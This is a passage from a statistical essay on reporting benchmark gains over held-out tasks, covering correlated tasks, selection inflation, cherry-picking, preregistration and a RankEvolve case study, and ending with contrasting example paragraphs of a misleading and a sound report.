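The upper limit is hard to believe, since no task gained more than 2.4 points. It is so high because the formula assumes that the gains themselves follow a symmetric bell curve.

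A forecast based on ranks doesn't need that assumption. If the new task comes from the same population as the other twelve, its gain is equally likely to take any of the 13 places in the combined order. The chance is 11 in 13 (85%) that it falls between −8.0 and +2.4, 1 in 13 (8%) that it is below −8.0, and 3 in 13 (23%) that it is below +0.6. These are averages over repeated samples, so they don't remove the uncertainty about the failure rate. A range with a 95% chance of containing the new gain would require at least 39 tested tasks.

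Testing more tasks narrows the forecast only slightly, because it doesn't reduce the variation between tasks. With 48 tasks in the same proportions, the standard formula's forecast would narrow from ±7.7 points to ±6.7.

The interval for the median runs from +0.6 to +1.9, but four of the twelve gains lie outside it. Readers can easily mistake this interval for a forecast of the gain on an untested task.

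### Related tasks

These calculations all assume that the tasks are independent. But tasks in one benchmark often share sources, as Oh points out, so a method that fails on one may well fail on the others. Suppose the twelve tasks come from three sources with four tasks each, and the gains within a source have a correlation of ρ. For estimating the mean, they are worth only

12 / (1 + 3ρ)

independent tasks. That is 12 when ρ is 0, 4.8 when it is 0.5 and 3 when it is 1. At 0.5, the standard error of the mean gain rises from 0.98 to about 1.54.

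*Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between model rankings on OlympiadBench and OmniMath, two sets of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The second set therefore adds very little to a ranking of those models. But a new method can still change scores differently on two datasets that rank models identically, so researchers should check the correlation between gains on the two datasets where they can.

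One remedy is to bootstrap whole sources instead of single tasks, as *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) does, keeping all the items from each source together. For the twelve-task example, suppose both failures come from the same source:

| Source | Gains | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2.4, +1.8, +1.5, +1.1 | +1.70 |
| B | +2.1, +1.9, +1.6, +1.3 | +1.73 |
| C | +0.9, +0.6, −6.0, −8.0 | −3.13 |

About 30% of the draws leave out source C and give a mean of about +1.7. About 4% contain only source C, drawn three times, and give −3.1. The interval is −3.1 to +1.7, wider than the −2.0 to +1.6 from resampling single tasks. Three sources are too few for this method, and even the wider interval is probably too narrow. A t-interval based on the three source means runs from −6.8 to +7.0.

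With so few sources, the result can also be falsely reassuring. If the −8.0 task shared a source with the three best tasks, and the −6.0 task shared one with the next three, the source means would be −0.40, −0.28 and +0.98, and resampling by source would give an interval of −0.4 to +1.0. The interval is narrow because gains from the same source offset the failures, which are as large as before.

Researchers who use the method acknowledge this weakness. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a robotics benchmark, resamples ten tasks at a time, keeping all 50 attempts at each, and warns that the true coverage of its intervals is not established with ten clusters. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resamples the 12 code repositories behind the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It finds that this can change the ranking of models, but treats it as a stress test because there are so few repositories. It also resamples tasks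 within each repository, which suits a claim about new tasks from the same 12. Resampling whole repositories is more relevant to a user whose code comes from a different repository.

### How held out a task is

A task can be held out to different degrees. In the weakest form, researchers build a method on some of a dataset's queries and test it on the rest. Testing on a new dataset from the same suite is stricter, and testing on a new source or a new kind of task is stricter still. Test data are most secure when developers can't see them at all. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that will test models on such data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

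Tuning and selection make the label less meaningful even when nobody trains on the task, as with the team mentioned earlier that tries ten versions and keeps the best. If no version has a true effect, and the mean gains over twelve tasks have independent errors with a standard error of 0.98 points, the best-scoring version will show a gain of about 1.5 points on average. Versions of one method tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

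Training on similar tasks is harder to detect. A language model may have been trained on a benchmark's documents, or on papers about which techniques work on that benchmark, long before anyone uses the model to build a search method. Results on a partly compromised task still have some value. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that some kinds of dependence between a model and its test data don't always invalidate an inference, though the error bounds may become much wider.

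### RankEvolve

In *RankEvolve*, Nian, Park and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.2 repeatedly rewrite the code of BM25. Each version's score on 12 datasets guided the search for better versions. Six datasets came from BEIR and six from BRIGHT, a suite of searches that require reasoning. The score gave 80% of the weight to Recall@100, the share of relevant documents in the first hundred results, and 20% to nDCG@10.

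After 300 steps, they tested the best program on 16 datasets that had played no part in the search. They report these averages, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Held-out datasets | BM25, nDCG@10 | Evolved program, nDCG@10 | Gain | Gain in Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT (6) | 10.55 | 11.79 | +1.24 | +5.40 |
| BEIR (8) | 48.16 | 47.90 | −0.26 | +1.48 |
| TREC Deep Learning (2) | 62.16 | 64.57 | +2.41 | +1.08 |

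Nian and colleagues conclude that the program generalises well and has not merely overfitted. The combined score rose by 2.45 points on the held-out datasets, which gives this some support. But it rose by 4.28 points on the 12 datasets that guided the search, so only 57% of the gain carried over. Selection probably explains part of the drop, and differences between the two sets of datasets may explain the rest.

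The paper gives only averages for the held-out datasets. The average change of −0.26 on BEIR could come from eight losses of about a quarter of a point, or from seven gains of 1 point and one loss of about 9. Readers can't calculate a median gain, a win rate or an interval over datasets, and can't tell whether the program fails badly on any dataset. The significance tests compare results query by query, so they support a claim about new queries on these datasets but don't account for variation between datasets.

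The 16 datasets are also related to each other and to the ones that guided the search. Both TREC Deep Learning sets search the same documents. Three of the six held-out BRIGHT datasets and four of the six used in the search come from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. If each suite counts as one source, the mean gain in nDCG@10 is +1.13, with a t-interval from −2.2 to +4.5. This test is harsh, because three sources could hardly establish anything, but the evidence that the program would improve nDCG@10 on an unfamiliar kind of search is still weaker than "16 held-out datasets" suggests. The evidence on recall, which rose in all three suites and was the main target of the search, is better.

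Nian and colleagues also used the held-out datasets to compare different starting programs. They report that giving the language model more freedom to change the code improved scores both on these datasets and on the ones that guided the search. However, their freest version had 300 steps and the others had 200. With 200 steps each, the freest version scored higher than the next freest on the datasets that guided the search (44.35 to 43.31) but lower on the held-out ones (51.20 to 51.33).

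Anyone who now picks a version by its held-out scores is using those datasets for selection. The choice of the main program didn't depend on the held-out scores, because it also had the highest score on the original 12 datasets.

### Held-out queries and very small tasks

*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026), a later study involving two of the RankEvolve researchers, took a different approach. It split the queries in each of BRIGHT's twelve datasets, using 60% for the search and 40% for testing. Separate programs were evolved for each dataset, so the test measures how well a program handles new queries on the collection it was built for.

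The paper reports the result for every dataset, so intervals can be calculated for the mean, median and win rate. Its method has a mean gain in nDCG@10 of +2.3 points over an earlier method, AdaEvolve, with a median gain of +2.0 and wins on nine of the twelve datasets. If the datasets were independent, the intervals would be −0.1 to +4.7 for the mean, −0.7 to +4.0 for the median and 43% to 95% for the win rate. Seven of the twelve come from StackExchange, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. These figures matter to someone who would run the search again on their own labelled queries.

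Someone who wants to reuse a finished program needs a different test. Lin and colleagues ran programs evolved on biology questions, unchanged, on four other datasets. They report that these programs scored 90% as high as programs evolved on each dataset, compared with 79% for AdaEvolve.

These percentages include what the unevolved program could already do. Compared with that program, the transferred programs gained 6.4 points on average, about two thirds of the 9.5 points gained by evolving on each dataset. AdaEvolve's transferred programs gained only 0.6 points out of a possible 6.1. Even the better method's gains were uneven: +18.7 points on theorem questions, +4.5 on robotics, +3.9 on earth science and −1.3 on coding problems.

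A benchmark can also have many tasks that are each too small to be informative. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve by learning from their own past work. Its office benchmark has 40 held-out jobs in nine families of one to eight jobs each. Two families appear only in the held-out set, so they test transfer more strictly than new jobs from familiar families do.

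As a control, Li and colleagues repeatedly tested an agent that never changed. In one series, it solved two more of the five report-writing jobs on the last test than on the first, two more of the five checklists, and one more job in each of two other families, but one fewer in each of the two unfamiliar families. A researcher who treated each family as a task would credit this unchanged agent with four wins, two losses, three ties and a mean gain of 9.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues therefore compare any improvement with the range of the unchanged agent's scores, which was as wide as 17.5 points on this benchmark.

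## Choosing the summary in advance and writing the report

An author who has the twelve gains can accurately write either that the method "gains 1.4 points and wins on 83% of tasks" or that it "shows no detectable average gain". A reader who sees only the first statement can't tell whether the author planned to report a median and a win rate or chose them after seeing that the mean was +0.10.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, calls this kind of switch a reward hack that researchers run on themselves, and says it is hard to see because every number they quote is true. In its example, one training method won on validation accuracy at a matched training step, and another won on the highest reward within the budget.

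Switching from the mean to the win rate after seeing the results can make a false claim much more likely. Suppose a method gains 1.4 points on five tasks in six and loses 7.0 points on the rest, so its true average gain is zero. A team tests it on twelve tasks drawn independently at random. A paired t-test on the mean shows a significant gain only if the sample contains no failures, so a team that sticks to the mean will wrongly announce an average improvement about 11% of the time. The sign test shows a significant gain if the sample contains two failures or fewer. A team that turns to wins whenever the mean shows no significant gain, and still describes the result as an average improvement, will therefore be wrong about 68% of the time. It would be right to claim only that the method helps on most tasks.

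Dropping tasks does harm even when the claim is only about wins. Suppose now that the method has no effect at all, so that each of the twelve tasks is a coin toss, and that the team will claim success if it wins on at least 80% of the tasks it reports:

| Tasks the team may drop after seeing the results | Wins it needs | Chance of a false success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 12 | 1.9% |
| One | 9 of 11 | 7.3% |
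| Two | 8 of 10 | 19.4% |

It is seldom hard to think of a reason why two datasets out of twelve were unsuitable.

Statisticians can correct for some of this freedom. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) describes a method that lets authors report the best of several analyses, 48 in its medical example, while controlling false positives. For the twelve gains, it would mean flipping their signs in all 4,096 possible ways and repeating every test the authors might have used. Suppose they would have reported the smaller of the p-values from the sign test and the Wilcoxon test. In 212 of the 4,096 patterns, at least one of these tests gives a p-value as small as the 0.039 that the sign test gave for the real results. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.052, which is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level. Adding the t-test could only raise it.

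### How far late choices can move a result

*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the choice of summary and other analysis options can change a ranking. It re-ranked 13 methods for predicting patients' survival, using results from an existing comparison on 18 cancer datasets, in 288 ways. The versions differed in which datasets they included, which of two accuracy measures they used, how they filled in results from failed runs, and whether they combined the datasets by mean, median, mean rank or number of first places. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one version, and four others reached second. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, reached third.

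The choice of datasets and accuracy measure usually affected the ranking more than the choice of summary. But replacing the mean with the median changed the ranking more than any other change to a single setting. Nießl and colleagues caution that many of the methods performed about equally well, so their ranks change easily.

Authors have even more freedom when they can pick any datasets. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 forecasting models on 13 datasets and then looked for the subsets that most favoured each model. By choosing the right four datasets, an author could present any of 6 models as the best and any of 10 as one of the top three. Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but an author with six could still place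 any of 10 models in the top three. These are worst cases, since there are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13 and few authors would search them all.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a method that nobody would expect to help, which deletes the first quarter of every time series before comparing it with others. The method beat the baseline on all twenty datasets in a subset picked from the archive, but results on the full archive confirmed that it was a bad idea. Outsiders have almost no way of knowing whether researchers chose their subset before or after computing the results.

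Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, invented a prediction method that they expected to be no improvement. In a test whose plan they had registered, it performed almost exactly like the standard method they had modified. They then changed the simulated data, dropped that standard method from the comparison and reported only the conditions that suited the new one. These changes made the new method look like an improvement, and they could give a plausible reason for each.

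### Reported win rates in feature selection

Those demonstrations show what authors could do, but not how often they do it. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, a meta-analysis by Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), covers 28 papers published from 1994 to 2025 on filter feature selection, which picks out the useful columns of a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. Ebiele and colleagues counted a new method as winning on a dataset only if it beat every baseline there. When a paper reported several set-ups, they recorded the most favourable one.

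The average win rate was 78% across the 25 papers for which it could be calculated. Seven of the ten papers with four or fewer datasets reported a win on every dataset, compared with one of the eight papers with ten or more datasets. The numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods together explained 33% of the variation in win rates.

Part of this pattern is expected from the number of datasets and baselines. It is easier to win on all of three datasets than on all of twelve, and easier to beat two baselines than eight. If all the methods were equally good, a new one would come first on a third of datasets against two baselines and on a ninth against eight. The recent results are therefore more surprising than the old ones. The average win rate fell from 100% before 2010 to 68.5% in the 2020s, but the average number of baselines rose from 2.6 to 7.7. Real progress may explain some of the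 recent wins, and weak baselines may explain others. Only six of the 28 papers compared the new method with keeping all the columns.

Ebiele and colleagues also recalculated one paper's average accuracy without its hardest dataset, on which the new method had narrowly lost to an older one. The average rose from 83.95% to 87.61%. Only four of the 28 papers had used that dataset.

AI developers also differ in which benchmarks they report. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collects developers' own scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. The 5,371 scores cover only 10.3% of the possible combinations, or about 15 benchmarks per configuration. The gaps may have innocent causes, such as the cost of testing, but with so many of them, a developer can easily leave out a bad result without readers noticing.

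### Keeping the best of several candidates

The more versions of a method a team tries, the more the winner's gain is inflated. *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which two candidates are equally good and their results have independent, normally distributed errors:

expected inflation = √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2π)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of the two results. If both equal the 0.98 points from the twelve-task example, the better of two useless versions would show a gain of 0.55 points on average, and the best of ten would show about 1.5.

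*4Cast Lab* (2026) reports a simulation of ten forecasting models on random walks, whose next step nobody can predict. The best of the ten still beat the plain random-walk forecast on the test data in 32% of the simulated datasets.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried this on Chatbot Arena. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them, so a developer allowed to choose which score to publish would have gained several places by luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues also found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

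Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, allowed for this kind of selection when they entered a competition to assess suicide risk from Reddit posts. They had only 1,635 labelled posts, by 153 authors, and they tested 31 standard techniques they had listed beforehand. Where possible, they compared the system with and without each technique on many resamples of the data, drawn by author. A technique passed if it won on at least 80% of the resamples, or 90% if they had picked it from a large set of candidates. They fixed both thresholds before running the comparisons. Five of the 31 techniques held up. Three had win rates of 89%, 93% and 99%, and the other two had effects far larger than any noise they had measured.

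Shelat and colleagues estimated that keeping the best of eight equally good candidates adds about 0.014 to its apparent gain, on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated this as 0.007 × √(2 ln 8), where 0.007 is the spread of the differences they measured. The formula slightly overstates the effect, and they treat their figure as an upper bound. The largest of eight independent normal draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 0.010. Even that is more than the 0.0084 gained by one of the techniques they accepted.

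They preferred win rates to confidence intervals because their resamples all came from the same authors and overlapped heavily. An interval that treats such resamples as independent narrows with every extra one, whether or not the change works. They learned this when a change whose interval excluded zero lost 0.0261 on the competition's leaderboard. Adding resamples doesn't make a win rate look more certain in the same way. But the win rate still depends on the same 153 authors, and a change that happened to suit them would win most of the resamples, so a win rate of 89% doesn't mean the change has an 89% chance of working.

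This win rate also differs from the 83% in the twelve-task example, which is a share of tasks. A rough equivalent for that example would be the share of draws with a positive mean gain when the twelve tasks are redrawn with replacement many times. That share is about 59%, so the method would fail the 80% rule despite winning on 83% of tasks. Authors who report a win rate should say what they counted.

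### Fixing the summary beforehand

The standard remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recommends it for behavioural experiments on these agents. The plan should name the main outcome, the statistical test, the rule for deciding the result and the grounds for excluding data. It should also disclose earlier trials, because a team that tried fifteen prompts before registering one may have picked it for giving the expected result. Vaccaro thinks ordinary benchmarks leave less room for such choices, since researchers share fixed test sets and standard metrics. However, researchers using these benchmarks must still choose how to summarise the results across tasks.

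AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration when *Reproducibility* (2025) reviewed the practice, but some researchers preregister anyway. The plan for *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) was time-stamped on October 3, 2026, and has a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later edit. A log records the date of every change since then. The plan also states that three of the training runs in one experiment took place before the team froze the plan.

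A plan for a benchmark comparison needs only a few lines, which should give the tasks, the baseline, the measure, the main summary and the rules for ties and exclusions. Someone could still run the test first and register the plan afterwards, as Pawel and colleagues acknowledge, and this would be easy on a public benchmark. A plan also doesn't prevent deliberate training on benchmark tasks, which Gordienko and colleagues studied.

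### When a late change is reasonable

Authors sometimes learn from the results that the summary they planned is unsuitable. For example, a mean percentage gain is meaningless if one baseline score turns out to be almost zero. Nießl and colleagues consider a change of measure acceptable if the authors justify and document it. Pawel and colleagues recommend dating and explaining each change.

They also suggest that researchers make such decisions blind, with the methods' names shuffled until the analysis is settled. In the twelve-task example, the analyst would see ten small differences in one direction and two large ones in the other, without knowing which system was which. The analyst would then have to choose between the mean and the median based on what the authors wanted to know.

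There is also a more general argument for tolerating a summary chosen late. The median of the twelve gains is +1.4 regardless of when someone decides to report it, and its interval of +0.6 to +1.9 suggests that it isn't due to chance. Switching to the median late mostly changes what is being reported, from the average gain to the gain on a typical task. This misleads readers only if they don't notice the change. If the paper gives the planned mean first and says that the authors added the median afterwards, readers can weigh both.

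That argument works for the median but not for a p-value, which depends on what the authors would have reported if the results had been different. It also doesn't justify excluding tasks unless the paper still includes the results for those tasks.

### What a sound report contains

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) lists ten minimum requirements for experimental papers in engineering and computing, including a defined unit of analysis, confidence intervals and an account of where the method does not help. For a claim about gains on unseen tasks, a report should give:

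- the claim and the population of tasks it covers, for example "English collections searched with short questions" instead of "unseen tasks";
- the main summary, when the authors chose it, and any later change;
- the mean and the median of the per-task gains, side by side;
- the number of wins, ties and losses, and how small a difference counts as a tie;
- the worst loss and the task where it occurred;
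- an interval that treats the tasks as the sample, or their sources if several tasks are related;
- the gain on every task, including any that the authors left out of the summary;
- an explanation of the large failures, and the experiment that tested it.

A report needs both the interval and the list of gains because the average gain can be precise even when gains vary a lot across tasks. *Rigor in AI* (2025) uses this distinction to illustrate how the same findings can give different impressions depending on what authors report.

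An explanation of a failure counts as tested if the authors changed the suspected cause and ran the failed tasks again.

### Two paragraphs about the same twelve gains

A misleading paragraph about the twelve-task example might read:

> Our method transfers robustly to unseen search tasks. Across twelve held-out datasets, it typically improves nDCG@10 by 1.4 points and beats the baseline on 83% of tasks (p = 0.04). Scores were lower on two datasets with atypical queries. Without these, the method improves every task, by an average of 1.5 points.

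Every number in it is correct. A sound paragraph might read as follows, with dataset names and a follow-up experiment that are as fictional as the gains:

> We tested the method on twelve held-out English search datasets, with the same search engine without expansion as the baseline. We chose the datasets and named the mean gain in nDCG@10 as our main result before running the test. The mean gain was +0.10 points (95% interval −2.05 to +2.25, treating datasets as independent), so we did not detect an average gain, but we cannot rule out a useful gain or a serious loss. After seeing this result, we also calculated the median, which was +1.4 (96% interval +0.6 to +1.9). The method won on ten datasets and lost on two, by 8.0 points on patents and 6.0 on tax rulings. The largest gain was 2.4. On the two losing datasets, the generated text often named the wrong product or law. Removing generated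 names reduced the losses to 2.1 and 1.4 points, but we have not tested this fix on other data. The method probably helps a little on most collections like these, but it can fail badly, so users should first try it on a labelled sample of their own queries. The changes, from best to worst, were +2.4, +2.1, +1.9, +1.8, +1.6, +1.5, +1.3, +1.1, +0.9, +0.6, −6.0 and −8.0.

The misleading paragraph makes a claim about all unseen search tasks, while the sound one covers only collections like the twelve tested. "Transfers robustly" also suggests that the method is safe to install, but it failed severely on two of the twelve tasks. Oh's advice to match the wording of a claim to its statistics would rule out the phrase.

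Many readers will take "typically improves nDCG@10 by 1.4 points" to mean an average gain, because the misleading paragraph doesn't identify the figure as a median or report that the mean is close to zero. The sound paragraph reports the planned mean first and identifies the median as a later addition.

The p-value of 0.04 comes from the sign test, so it isn't evidence of an average gain. It also isn't adjusted for the other tests the authors could have reported. The sound paragraph replaces it with intervals for the mean and the median.

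"Scores were lower" could describe a loss of half a point. The sound paragraph gives the size of both losses and compares them with the largest gain, so readers can see why the mean and median differ.

The misleading paragraph then cites "atypical queries" to justify recalculating the results without the failures. It offers no evidence that the queries are atypical, and a user with similar queries would get those losses. In the sound paragraph, the authors keep the failures in every figure and test their explanation by removing the suspected cause. They also say they haven't tried the fix elsewhere, which matters because a fix designed on two datasets may not work on a third.

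Only the sound paragraph lists all twelve gains. An abstract has no room for them, but it can include both results: "The method improved ten of twelve held-out datasets, with a median gain of 1.4 points, but two large losses left no detectable average gain."
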